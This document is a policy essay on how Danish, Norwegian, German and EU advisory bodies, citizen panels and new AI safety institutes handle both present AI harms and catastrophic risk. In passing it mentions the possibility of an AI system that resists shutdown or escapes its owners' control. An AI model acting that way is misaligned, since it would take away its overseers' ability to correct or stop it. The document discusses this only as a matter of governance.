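Citizen panels could make it easier to consider present harms and catastrophic risk together, because laypeople have no career tied to either concern. A panel on AI in welfare could ask one witness how often a program leads to false accusations against families, and the next whether the agency could still pay benefits if it had to switch the program off. But nobody on the panel has a duty to ask about catastrophe, and people tend to ask about things they know from their own lives or the news. The organisers also set the topic, and a panel on AI in schools has little reason to discuss engineered pathogens.

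### Influence and the loss of public funding

The clearest sign of political influence came early, after the Board's 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. This doesn't prove that the panel changed anyone's vote, since some politicians may already have opposed the research.

*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) notes that the conferences attracted growing attention abroad as a contribution to "scientific democracy", and uses one of them to examine the idea's limits and prospects. One limit is that a lay panel depends on its witnesses for facts. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, a claim that a dozen or so laypeople can hardly check in a weekend.

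While it was a public body, the Board received about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year from the government but did not take direction from it, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*. A third of the money paid for technology assessment and another third for public education. Although the Board was admired internationally, the government decided in late 2011 to end its funding, and it had to continue as a private foundation.

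According to EPTA, the foundation bought and merged with DeltagerDanmark in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) reports that it now has about 50 specialists and must find funding for its services. The old Board could use its own grant to study a remote danger that no client cared about, but Democracy X needs somebody to pay for such a study.

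### What 356 Danes thought about AI

The best Nordic evidence on how citizens rank near and distant AI risks comes from a different method, the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin introduced in 1988. Organisers survey a large group of people, inform them about a subject, let them discuss it, and survey them again to find out what the public would think if it had time to study the subject.

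TrygFonden, a Danish foundation that works on public safety, held such a poll with the Danish digital ministry on 3 and 4 February 2024. According to TrygFonden's *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024), more than 25,000 people received a first questionnaire, and 356 of them eventually took part. They received briefing material in advance and met in Nyborg to discuss AI in groups of up to 20. The organisers had chosen four topics beforehand: work, welfare, digital security, and democracy and the media. Each group wrote roughly three questions per topic for panels of researchers and organisations.

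| Statement | Agreed when recruited | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to new kinds of fake news that make it harder to know what is true | 80% | 91% |
| I am uneasy about whether society can handle digital crime that uses AI | 61% | 65% |
| I worry that we won't control the decisions AI makes in future | 50% | 39% |
| AI will harm Danish democracy | 35% | 30% |
| AI development should pause until we know more | 22% | 5% |
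| AI will lead to a catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population | 2% | Not asked |
| AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | Not asked |

Participants worried most about misinformation and crime, but the share who called themselves supporters of AI rose from 68% to 88%. They still did not trust companies to regulate themselves, and by the end 94% disagreed that there was no need for laws to limit the use of AI.

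The figures on catastrophe show how many participants were sure of an extreme future, but not how many wanted the government to guard against one. The statements were that AI *will* kill a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone. Someone who put the chance of this at 10% would have to disagree, even though they ought to be very worried. The participants also rejected the opposite prediction, that AI will almost abolish crime and war, which only 5% accepted.

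The drop in worry about control, from 50% to 39%, is harder to interpret. None of the four topics was advanced AI, so participants may have grown calmer about chatbots and diagnostic software without hearing the case that people could lose control of a much more capable system. Support for a pause may have fallen partly because participants became more worried about Denmark falling behind, a fear that TrygFonden suggests helps to explain the opposition to a pause. After the weekend, 91% thought the country risked falling behind if it did not invest in using AI, up from 75%.

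Participants could also make recommendations to the minister. TrygFonden sorted these into nine categories, none of which is about catastrophe. The largest covered AI education, critical thinking and equality (36%), followed by responsibility and regulation (14%) and the media and misinformation (13%). But when discussing hospitals and care homes, some of the Danish participants feared that dependence on AI could leave institutions paralysed when the technology failed. TAB and the German Ethics Council raised the same concern in their work on blackouts.

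TrygFonden admits that ethnic minorities and people with fewer resources were underrepresented in the group. Biased software is especially likely to harm these people, so the poll may understate concern about discrimination as well as about catastrophe.

### Whether the briefing decides the result

Critics of citizen panels object that participants start out knowing little about the subject, so whoever writes the briefing can steer them. In Nyborg, researchers from four universities checked the briefing material, and only 8% of the participants who had looked at it thought it was meant to push them in a particular direction. Only 2% of all participants named the written information as the biggest influence on their opinion, compared with 46% who named the group discussions and 41% who named the experts' answers.

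Participants also often raised the education of children and young people in both their questions and their recommendations, although it was not one of the four topics and the briefing did not directly address it.

These are good answers to a charge of propaganda, but they don't address omission. Readers are more likely to notice a slanted argument than a missing subject. Participants could add schools to the agenda because nearly everyone has attended one, but few could have added a model that resists shutdown.

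The timing also suggests that the preparation mattered more than participants thought. Support for AI had already risen from 68% to 80% when they arrived, which accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points gained overall. TrygFonden attributes this early rise to the briefing material, conversations with friends and general attention to AI. Nobody can separate their effects, because only participants answered the later questionnaires. A comparison group that stayed at home would have shown how much opinion was changing anyway.

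A consensus conference offers some protection here, because the panel chooses its own witnesses and can call someone who disputes the information pack. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* describes the citizens as setting the conference's agenda. But they need to know that a dispute exists before they can call a witness about it. Organisers who want a panel to judge both kinds of risk could include a page on each in the briefing, with the best objections, and leave the panel free to drop either.

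### Councils and committees in Denmark, Finland and Sweden

Denmark, like France, has separate bodies for bioethics and data ethics. The Danish Council on Ethics dates from 1987 and grew out of debates on medicine and genetics. The government created the Data Ethics Council in 2019. AI that helps people design pathogens would concern both councils.

In January 2025 the Data Ethics Council and Democracy X published a dialogue with young people about generative AI. Holm and colleagues collected 361 responses, mostly from students aged 16 to 25, through a digital platform used in class. The sample was not representative, and well over half the respondents came from southern Denmark. The organisers chose learning, deepfakes and personal relationships as the themes.

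Just over half of the students found generative AI helpful at school, but some warned that it made them lazy. Students also worried that deepfakes would destroy trust and be used for revenge, bullying and blackmail, and one in ten asked for a ban or regulation. Half wanted more knowledge and clearer public positions on the use of AI. The dialogue describes present harms in detail, including the loss of skills, but its themes gave students no obvious reason to mention a catastrophe.

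In Finland, members of parliament do this work themselves through the Committee for the Future, a permanent committee since 2000 whose 17 members study long-term change and the effects of technology. In 2022 it hosted the first world summit of similar committees, and the second, held in Uruguay in September 2023, was about AI. The committee can choose its own subjects, so it could take up loss of control over AI without waiting for a request. Its members also vote on laws, which no ethics council can do.

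Sweden divides the task among several bodies. It has had a national council on medical ethics since 1985, and a research secretariat in parliament supports parliamentary committees. For AI, the government appointed a temporary commission in December 2023, mainly to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden. The commission reported in November 2024 and, like Germany's Data Ethics Commission, can't return to the subject as the technology changes.

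### Norway's study of superintelligence

The Norwegian Board of Technology, an independent public body that advises parliament and government, has gone furthest in studying advanced AI. In *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025), the board wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level, "may be just a few years away".

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) followed this with a full report in December 2025, written with the Norwegian Human Rights Institution. Teknologirådet (2025) defines superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human abilities, and notes that consciousness is not considered a requirement. The German Ethics Council had defined strong AI by its inner life and left superintelligence out of its 2023 opinion. The Norwegian definition avoids that problem because it allows for a system to be dangerous without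 having a mind.

Teknologirådet names three central questions in the debate: how fast AI will develop, whether superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence, and whether people could control it. On speed, it reports a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 10% chance that machines would outperform people in most kinds of task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It also gives the opposing view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly because organisations take time to adopt it.

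The authors then imagine Norway and the world in 2030 under four kinds of control. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligence, power and human rights* summarises the conclusions:

| Who controls superintelligence | Main concern or hope |
|---|---|
| Companies | Rights come to depend on contracts and the market, and countries depend on foreign suppliers |
| States | Governments become too strong for courts, parliaments or citizens to restrain |
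| Global institutions | Shared rules become essential, since single states are unlikely to manage alone |
| Everyone, and therefore no one | Nobody bound by law is responsible for protecting rights |

In 2019, Armin Grunwald treated superintelligence as a vision to interpret, whereas the Norwegians used scenarios. They also used human rights as a shared criterion. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens and a company that loses control of its system both endanger those rights, which is why the two belong in one report. Their approach puts into practice much of what Silja Voeneky proposed in 2018.

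The scenarios, however, are mainly about who holds power. In three of the four, somebody controls the superintelligence, and the fourth starts from many competing owners. A single system that its lawful owner can't correct doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The Norwegian Board of Technology warns that losing control of highly autonomous AI could have severe consequences, and calls the ability to keep control a key challenge. But its remedies are general, such as auditability, transparency, the distribution of power and better enforcement of rules, and they don't include a test that a model must pass before release.

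The Norwegian Board of Technology made more practical recommendations in the earlier *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*. It asked for a national function to identify disinformation campaigns, and for a permanent national capacity to analyse threats from AI and develop risk scenarios. A ministry could set up both, and together they would cover a present harm and at least part of catastrophic risk.

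When the Norwegian Board of Technology consulted citizens, it asked only about AI in the near future. In a workshop it reported on in June 2025, 26 randomly selected people discussed AI in public services. According to the Board's *Citizen workshop*, its staff wrote three stories for the workshop, about a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and software that predicts which young people need help. The participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board.

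The participants were positive about AI overall and gave the authorities eight pieces of advice. They wanted strong data protection and equal access, and warned that AI can't always replace human professionals. They also advised caution with predictive software and said the authorities should "start where the consequences are small". That advice would suit a frontier model too, but the stories gave the participants no reason to apply it to one. Because its staff wrote the stories and led the groups, the Board had more influence over the agenda than the organisers of a consensus conference would.

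Norwegian analysts studied superintelligence, while Norwegian citizens discussed welfare services. The Board's project on artificial general intelligence could bring the two groups together. EPTA's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* lists the project as running from May 2025 to October 2026. Its stated aims are to find a working definition of such AI and to explore what it could mean for Norway. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Scenarios for artificial general intelligence* describes a plan that included scenario workshops as well as an expert group. In the Danish form of such a workshop, citizens work with other groups to develop a shared vision and a plan of action. In that setting, for example, a nurse could tell the experts how long her ward would manage without the AI system they were describing.

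## How agreement is written, and the charge that it removes politics

Citizens at a Danish consensus conference write their conclusions within days, while members of the German Ethics Council may work on a text for more than two years. The council members have to write it despite disagreeing about when life begins, when it ends and what the state may demand of anyone. When they all sign, the signatures don't show whether they settled a dispute or avoided it.

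### From working group to vote

A small working group meets in private and writes the first draft. The group on climate ethics had six members in 2024, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2024*. A spokesperson then presents the draft to the full council, which discusses it and votes. Most members therefore respond to a text that a few colleagues have already written, and adding a missing subject at that stage makes a lot of extra work for the group.

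Under the Ethics Council Act, members who disagree may say so in the opinion. The German Ethics Council (2025) details this in its current rules of procedure, which are newer than its AI opinion. If an opinion contains rival positions, the council normally lists members by name under the one they chose, but it doesn't name those who abstain. It expects anyone who plans to contradict the majority in the media to explain the disagreement to colleagues first and to record it in the opinion.

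Outsiders have no right to watch most of this. Full meetings were normally public under the 2018 rules, but the 2025 rules let the council or its board decide. The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk has long objected to experts meeting in private on questions it thinks belong in parliament and public debate.

### Wording that opponents can share

In February 2015 the council published an opinion on brain death and organ donation. Its members disagreed about whether a brain-dead person is dead. The council's chair, Christiane Woopen, told the Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association, that they nevertheless agreed that the complete and irreversible loss of brain function is the right criterion for removing organs, provided the person or the family has consented. This is an incompletely theorised agreement of the kind that Stix and Maas recommended for AI, because the members agreed on when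 surgeons may remove organs without agreeing on why.

Members can also agree on a sentence describing their disagreement. *Pressekonferenz zur Vorstellung der Stellungnahme des Ethikrates zur Präimplantationsdiagnostik* (Catenhusen, 2011) quotes such a sentence from an opinion on embryo testing, which states that nobody can determine the constitutional status of an embryo in the laboratory without dispute. Supporters and opponents of a ban on the tests could both accept that.

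A third kind of wording is less useful because it leaves open both the action and the reasons for it, whereas the brain-death wording leaves only the reasons open. In its 2023 opinion on AI, the German Ethics Council asked for "well-balanced" standards of transparency that would also protect intellectual property and trade secrets. A software company can read this as permission to keep its model secret, and a rejected benefit claimant can read it as a right to learn how the model works, so the wording resolves none of their dispute.

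Alexander Bogner, a sociologist at the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna, has studied how ethics councils reach such texts and described his findings to the German council in a talk printed in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Ethikberatung und öffentliche Verantwortung* (2016). He found that members who have to produce a result on time often leave their deepest convictions unspoken, because debates about first principles tend to divide people further. Most of the discussion relies on informed common sense. One member told him that lawyers had a very strong position, while the group handled ethical questions with "reflected everyday understanding".

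Lawyers are influential because existing law gives everyone a fixed point of reference. That may have affected the AI opinion. German law already prohibited many forms of discrimination in 2023, so members had statutes and rulings to work from. No statute dealt with losing control of an advanced AI system, so a committee that relies on existing law would have little to work from on that risk.

Bogner's example of a successful pragmatic agreement was American abortion law. Following Cass Sunstein, he described the freedom to choose an abortion in the first six months of pregnancy as a fragile arrangement that lasted because people with different outlooks supported it. The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional protection for abortion in 2022. An agreement without shared reasons can work for decades, but its supporters have no common argument to defend it with when someone attacks it.

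### Two opinions that split openly

In 2011 the question was whether doctors could test embryos for genetic disorders before placing them in the womb. A working group met ten times, the council held a public hearing, and the full council then spent four whole days on the text. Members adopted the factual part almost unanimously and split on what the law should be, as the Deutscher Ethikrat (2011) reported:

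- Thirteen members wanted to allow testing within limits. For couples with a high genetic risk, they argued, it could prevent a lawful abortion later in the pregnancy.
- Eleven wanted a ban. They held that people who create an embryo artificially have a special responsibility for it and may not create it with a view to discarding it. They also expected the permitted uses to spread.
- One member wrote a separate vote for allowing tests that identify embryos able to develop, with a binding list of conditions.

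This accounts for 25 of the 26 members. The opinion's contents list gives each of the three votes its own heading. Catenhusen, himself a member, told journalists that parliament had to decide, and that a majority decision was the right way to do it. Another member told the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk that the council can't settle an ethical question by counting its own votes, because it doesn't represent the public. Norbert Lammert, then president of the Bundestag, praised the divided opinion for giving members of parliament the relevant information and a weighing of the arguments, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2011*.

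The split over Covid vaccination is harder to interpret. On 2 December 2021 the federal and state governments asked for an assessment of a general duty to be vaccinated. Twenty days later the German Ethics Council (2021) recommended extending the existing duty, which covered staff in certain institutions. Twenty members voted for this and four against, but the twenty disagreed about who should be vaccinated. Thirteen wanted to include all adults who could have the vaccine, while seven wanted to include only those at particular risk, such as the elderly.

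Of the 24 members, 83% supported some extension, but only 54% supported the general duty the governments had asked about. Someone who read only the newspaper headline would have missed the difference.

In the German Ethics Council's *Ethical Orientation on the Issue of General Mandatory Vaccination* (2021), the seven members who favored a mandate only for risk groups argued that the state must choose the mildest measure that works, and that protecting the people most likely to need intensive care would prevent hospitals from collapsing. The thirteen answered that a duty for risk groups would always lag behind the next wave, and that children and young adults would face new restrictions as a result. Each of these two groups got its own section. The recommendations give only the number of opponents, four, although the council set out general arguments against a mandate earlier in the text.

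The member who led the council's pandemic group told idw, a German science news service, that the council's real strength was that it included other positions in its recommendations, marked as alternatives, instead of simply outvoting them. That fairly describes how the seven fared in 2021, but it fits the four much less well.

### The missing votes of 2023

Members of the council disagreed on parts of the 2023 AI opinion, but its contents list has no heading for a dissenting vote, and the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) mentioned no disagreement in its press release. Besides the footnote on whether machines could ever understand anything, the text records a split over software that monitors pupils' attention and emotions through cameras and microphones. None of the members thought current technology justified this. Some were open to it in future if it demonstrably improved learning and respected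 privacy, while others wanted a ban. The council did not say which members, or how many, held each view.

This small split is evidence that the other agreements were real, because members recorded a second view on classroom cameras and could easily have done the same on medicine or public administration. Theologians, doctors and humanist philosophers could also be expected to agree that software should not fully replace teachers.

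However, the members were agreeing on answers to the particular questions they were asked. In 2011 and 2021, politicians had to decide whether to permit, prohibit or compel something, so the members had to take sides. The 2023 question about authorship didn't require that, because a member could answer "it depends on the use" without opposing anyone.

A harder question would have been whether the state should forbid a company to train an AI system unless the company can show that people will be able to stop it. The council's split in 2014 over whether dangerous biological experiments should need a licence suggests that this question would have divided the members. The lack of dissent in 2023 is therefore not evidence of what members thought of catastrophic AI risk.

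Bogner's research suggests another possible explanation. He found that members who reached consensus on contested questions of values did so partly through strategic behaviour. On the storage of human tissue for research, a minority decided that working out its own legal position was too much effort. On cloning, some members thought the issue had no practical importance for research, so they let the common view stand. A member who worried about superintelligence in 2023 might have gone along with the others for similar reasons, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and members must keep their private discussions confidential.

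### The charge of depoliticisation

More broadly, critics complain that ethics councils depoliticise conflicts over power or interests by turning them into questions for experts. This complaint applies even when every member is sincere.

Suppose a city wants to give its hospital records to a company to train a diagnostic model. Patients object that the company will own the model and sell it back to the city, and nurses fear for their jobs. The city asks an ethics committee, which recommends a careful balance between privacy and medical progress. Even if the balance is a good one, it doesn't settle who should own the model or what happens to the nurses' jobs, and the people who raised these concerns aren't on the committee. The city can now proceed and say that it has dealt with the ethics.

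Several scholars have found versions of this in EU policy. In *Governing through Expertise* (2020), the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet argues that when officials risk losing control of a dispute, as they did over public money for embryonic stem cell research, they turn to ethics experts to keep the decision inside the administration. The timing of a request therefore matters, because a government that consults a council during a public dispute may be seeking either help with the question or an end to the dispute.

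In *Governing by Values* (2009), the legal philosopher Mariachiara Tallacchini described EU ethics as a soft instrument with hard effects. Biotechnology patents are a good example because they directly concern ownership. Elected politicians fought for a long time over whether companies should be able to patent genes and living things, and in 1995 the European Parliament rejected a first version of the patent law. The version that passed in 1998 gave an appointed body, the European Group on Ethics, a formal role in evaluating the ethical aspects of biotechnology. The politicians still wrote several prohibitions into the law themselves, including one on patents for human cloning.

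Van Dijk, Casiraghi and Gutwirth (2021) use the word "ethification" for the spread of ethics bodies, codes and assessments into the governance of digital technology. They are especially concerned about fields such as data protection, where people already have legal rights. Someone whose rights are violated can go to court, follow an established procedure and seek a remedy. If officials start to describe the same problem as an ethical one, that person may be left with an ethical principle instead of a legal claim.

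Ben Wagner made this point most sharply in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that when governments can't or won't regulate, companies can offer ethical commitments as an easier alternative and choose the ones that suit them. He still saw a place for ethics, but wanted outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of how any ethical commitment relates to existing law.

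The 2023 opinion partly fits these descriptions. The German Ethics Council wrote that it would examine basic ideas about human beings rather than focus on the legal landscape. But it also discussed the market power of online platforms and chose four fields in which some people have much more power than others. On discrimination, it did the opposite of what the critics describe. It argued that choosing between standards of fairness is an ethical and political decision, because software can't satisfy all of them at once. It wanted the choice to be made through democratic procedures rather than left to developers, and it wanted people to be able to reopen it as often as necessary.

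Most of these critics write about data, patents and public services, and their concerns are close to those of the ethics camp. But their argument applies at least as well to catastrophic risk. If a few companies build systems that could endanger everyone, people will disagree about who may impose such a risk, who profits from it and who has the authority to stop it. A committee that responds by calling for "responsible innovation" removes the politics from this dispute too.

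### Metzinger's red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described how this can happen during drafting. He belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Unlike a national ethics council, the group was temporary and included many industry representatives. By Metzinger's count, only four members were ethicists.

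He and a colleague were assigned to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. As he recounted in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, his examples included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand and control. The chair first asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. Some of the prohibitions disappeared, and the rest became "critical concerns".

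Metzinger's list included citizen scoring, which is a present harm, and uncontrollable AI, which is close to what the safety camp fears. The negotiators weakened the whole list rather than trading one danger against the other, because they disagreed about whether to have any firm prohibitions.

The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) include a short passage on possible longer-term concerns and recommend reviewing them regularly. According to a footnote, some people count superintelligence among these concerns, while many others consider it unrealistic. Both sides could accept that sentence, which did not require anyone to act.

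This is one participant's account, and other members may remember the discussions differently. Metzinger also thought that the guidelines, for all their faults, were the best anyone had produced so far. The soft wording did not prevent a binding law. Legislators restored one of his three examples in the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring but exempts military systems and contains no ban on AI that people can't control.

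### Hard and soft impacts

Which issues go to an ethics committee also affects the result. *Risk and Soft Impacts* (2012), by the Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder, explains why public debate takes the hard impacts of technology more seriously than the soft ones. Hard impacts are plainly harmful, measurable and clearly caused by the technology. Soft impacts are effects on habits, relationships and values. People disagree about whether these are bad, can't easily measure them, and share responsibility for them through how they use the technology.

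Engineers and officials usually accept responsibility for hard impacts and treat soft ones as a private matter. Someone who worries that chatbots are changing friendship will hear that nobody has to use one. Ethics councils are a place to raise such worries. Bogner suggested that "ethics" may be turning into a container for every objection that an economically driven debate about innovation would otherwise push aside.

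An AI catastrophe that nobody can quantify doesn't fit either category.

| Effect | Plainly harmful? | Measurable? | Clear cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from a chemical plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit software that wrongly accuses families | Yes | Yes, after an audit | Mostly |
| Teenagers who prefer chatbots to friends | Disputed | In part | No, since users also choose |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes | Its probability is not | Disputed |

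Almost everyone agrees that mass death is bad, so loss of control resembles a hard impact in the first respect, but it resembles a soft one in the other two. As a result, risk assessors and ethicists can each sincerely believe that the subject belongs to the other group. Risk assessors ask for a probability and don't get one, while ethicists look for a conflict of values and, at first sight, see only a disagreement about facts.

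The table also shows that present harms can be hard impacts as well as soft ones. Wrongful accusations generated by benefit software are about as hard as a social harm can be, and a council that discusses them only as a question of values understates the evidence.

Catastrophic risk does involve a conflict of values, over whether anyone may impose a risk on people who have not accepted it. Some people would accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for new medicines and others would not, but a company that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on both groups. The German council addressed a similar conflict in its biosecurity opinion, also without assigning a probability to the risk.

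### Organised dissent

Bogner's research is also the best reply to the charge of depoliticisation. In his account, people who moralise a conflict about values assume that only one answer is decent and try to convert their opponents, while people who "ethicise" it accept that disagreement will last and look for an arrangement they can live with for now. A council with members of different faiths and disciplines already assumes the second approach.

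He found that such a council seldom gets beyond a "rational dissent", in which members have sorted their disagreement into a few well-argued positions. This shows politicians that expertise can't settle the matter and that they have to vote. Early on, the chair of Austria's bioethics commission promised the chancellor a unanimous opinion on stem cells but couldn't deliver it. Disability groups had set up a rival commission to give the government a second opinion, but it soon dissolved, probably because its members realised that the official one never presented a single view.

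In Austria, the disability groups had less reason to keep their own venue once the official one aired its disagreements. If the same holds for AI, a council may do more to prevent hostile camps by publishing well-argued disagreements than by producing a smooth consensus. One commission is weak evidence, though, and Bogner was guessing at the members' motives.

The philosopher Matthias Kettner objected after the talk that dissent can't be the aim of a discussion, and that people can at most aim to agree on what they disagree about. Bogner answered that he was describing what councils do, not recommending it. He conceded that because councils are pragmatic, members may raise fundamental doubts only during coffee breaks, and people who think compromise on a moral question is itself wrong don't fit in comfortably. He suggested that a citizen panel might work alongside a council and contradict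 it.

His defence works well for embryo testing and fairly well for vaccination. It doesn't cover the 2023 AI opinion, in which the members didn't set out opposing positions on advanced AI for politicians to vote on. The charge that councils remove politics is therefore strongest when a council agrees, which is also when its advice looks most authoritative.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies use ethical language to avoid regulation, but warns critics against dismissing moral philosophy for that reason. Someone who objects that nurses had no say in the sale of hospital records is making a moral argument about fairness. Without ethics, the critic could say that the nurses lost, but not that anyone wronged them. Her argument defends ethical reasoning but not any particular committee, because a council can reason carefully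 about a question that leaves out what people are fighting about.

### How to tell joining from leaving out

A consensus text can prevent rival camps from forming by joining the two concerns, so that each side finds its own reasons in the same measures, or by leaving out whatever would have divided the two sides. The signatures look the same either way, but a reader can check the documents for the difference.

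| What to look for | Concerns joined | Dispute left out |
|---|---|---|
| The divisive question | Appears, with the possible answers | Doesn't appear, or only as a definition |
| Excluded subjects | The authors give a reason | The authors give none |
| Disagreement | Positions with arguments and numbers | "Some" and "others", or nothing |
| Recommendations | Someone must act, and could fail to | Both sides can claim to comply already |
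| Shared measures | Dropping either concern would change them | Each concern has its own separate measures |

The last row is the most demanding. The German Ethics Council's recommendation on human skills meets it, because the recommendation is meant to protect individuals' autonomy and sense of self as well as society's ability to cope when the technology it depends on fails. The recommendation therefore combines concern for individuals with concern about large failures, at least for disasters caused by a breakdown.

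The council, by contrast, appears to have omitted superintelligence, since it gave no reason for leaving it out and recorded no disagreement about it. The expert group in Brussels falls between these cases, because it reported that people disagreed about superintelligence but did not link the disagreement to any choice.

These signs are evidence about the document, not its authors' motives. Members may leave out a subject because they consider it trivial, ran out of time or fear a quarrel, and the document will look the same in each case. They can remove much of the doubt by adding one paragraph that states what they excluded, why, and whether anyone objected.

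## What governments do with the advice, and whether rival camps form anyway

An ethics council's opinion can be candid about its members' disagreements and still change nothing. Researchers who study technology assessment (TA) count more than new laws as influence. In *Bridges between Science, Society and Policy* (2004), the result of a European research project, Michael Decker, Miltos Ladikas and colleagues defined impact as any change in what the people involved in a debate know, think or do. By that definition, a report has had an impact if a politician understands the subject better but votes the same way. The definition is fair to TA offices, since parliaments never vote on most of their reports, but almost any report that somebody reads meets it.

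### From advice to votes

Votes are a stricter measure of the advice's influence. In July 2011, four months after the German Ethics Council had split over embryo testing, the Bundestag voted 326 to 260 to allow the tests within limits. The majority was almost as narrow as the council's. Members of parliament may have taken their reasons from the council's opinion, or both bodies may have reflected a divided country.

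But the Bundestag did not follow the council on Covid vaccination. In December 2021 a large majority of the council wanted to extend compulsory vaccination. In April 2022 the Bundestag rejected, by 378 votes to 296, a bill that would have covered people aged 60 and over. A milder variant of the virus had spread in the meantime, which weakened the case for compulsion. The biosecurity law the council recommended never reached a vote.

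The 2023 opinion on AI wasn't tied to any pending decision. Wolfgang Schäuble had requested it as president of the Bundestag to complement two parliamentary inquiries, but one finished in autumn 2020 and the other in 2021, the year he left that office. By the time the council delivered its opinion, the main rules on AI were being negotiated in Brussels.

It is hard to trace any German law back to the opinion. The council's most specific proposal was to examine whether officials should have to justify following a program's advice. Germany's main AI statute since then covers a different subject, designating the authorities that supervise the market under the EU's AI Act (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The opinion may have changed how some officials think about automated decisions, but legislation would not show that.

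TAB's study of AI and biological weapons also went to different politicians from those who had ordered it, since the research committee of one Bundestag commissioned it and the committee of the next received it. In the foreword, the new committee calls the study a sound basis of information for research, security and defence policy, but does not promise legislation. The printed paper is dated 10 June 2026, two days after the government decided to found an institute for AI safety.

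### The AI Office and its two advisory bodies

That institute is one of several new bodies with technical staff that have taken over parts of the subject. The most powerful in the EU is the European Commission's AI Office. It had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 38 more people would join to monitor AI companies. By comparison, the German Ethics Council has four research officers.

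The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For the most advanced models, the rules cover both threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and ask for access to the model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It also enforces the bans on manipulative AI and unfair social scoring when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Anyone may send the office a complaint.

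The AI Office is formally responsible for both concerns, but the duties take effect at different times. According to the European Commission, legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. A company can already be fined under the Act for neglecting loss of control, but not yet for neglecting its duties for hiring software, although ordinary discrimination law still protects applicants. Critics of the extinction warnings feared this order in 2023. However, the official reason for scaling back the Act was competitiveness, and the first duties put forward for delay were those that affect the most companies.

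The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes two bodies that advise the office. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts concentrates on general-purpose models and systemic risks, while an Advisory Forum with members from companies, universities and campaign groups covers the Act more broadly. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat in the Forum, alongside 174 members who serve for two years, according to FRA (2026).

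The panel has more formal power than the forum, whose members can only advise. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that panel members can, by a simple majority, send the office an alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation or to stricter duties for the developer. A campaigner who thinks a model discriminates therefore has a weaker formal route than a panel member who thinks it might escape control.

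But the panel is more mixed than its task suggests. The European Commission lists its chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2019 called the split between near- and long-term concerns a mistake. Charlotte Stix, who proposed incompletely theorised agreements for AI, is a member, as are Yoshua Bengio and several people from organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. Judith Simon, who led the German Ethics Council's work on AI, and Raja Chatila, who served on France's pilot committee for digital ethics, are also members. The councils' most tangible contribution may be that people used to arguing about AI with theologians and lawyers now advise on frontier models.

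### National institutes

France announced its institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025. It's a network of the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and other state bodies, with no legal structure of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry. Its work includes studying systemic risks to national security and testing models. Complaints about personal data go to the data protection authority, and questions of principle go to the digital ethics committee.

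The Netherlands started instead with harms that unsupervised algorithms had already caused. In January 2023, after the childcare benefits affair, its data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The department publishes regular reports on the risks, focusing mainly on discrimination, arbitrary decisions and lack of transparency.

In Germany, the National Security Council, a committee of ministers, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. The official announcement followed on 31 August. For now the institute is "virtual", with staff from two existing agencies. The cybersecurity office, BSI, works on security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, works on safety. The institute's motto is that AI must remain controllable, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut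 kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

The institute's scope is unsettled. Pralle and colleagues read the founding decision as mainly about cybersecurity, while current proposals would add weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Hardly anyone in this debate wants the institute to study discrimination. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, written for the think tank Kira, Fox and Leicht (2025) argued that it should examine only risks to national security, not AI's social effects in general. Bitkom (2026) wanted it limited to research on frontier models, with no power to regulate.

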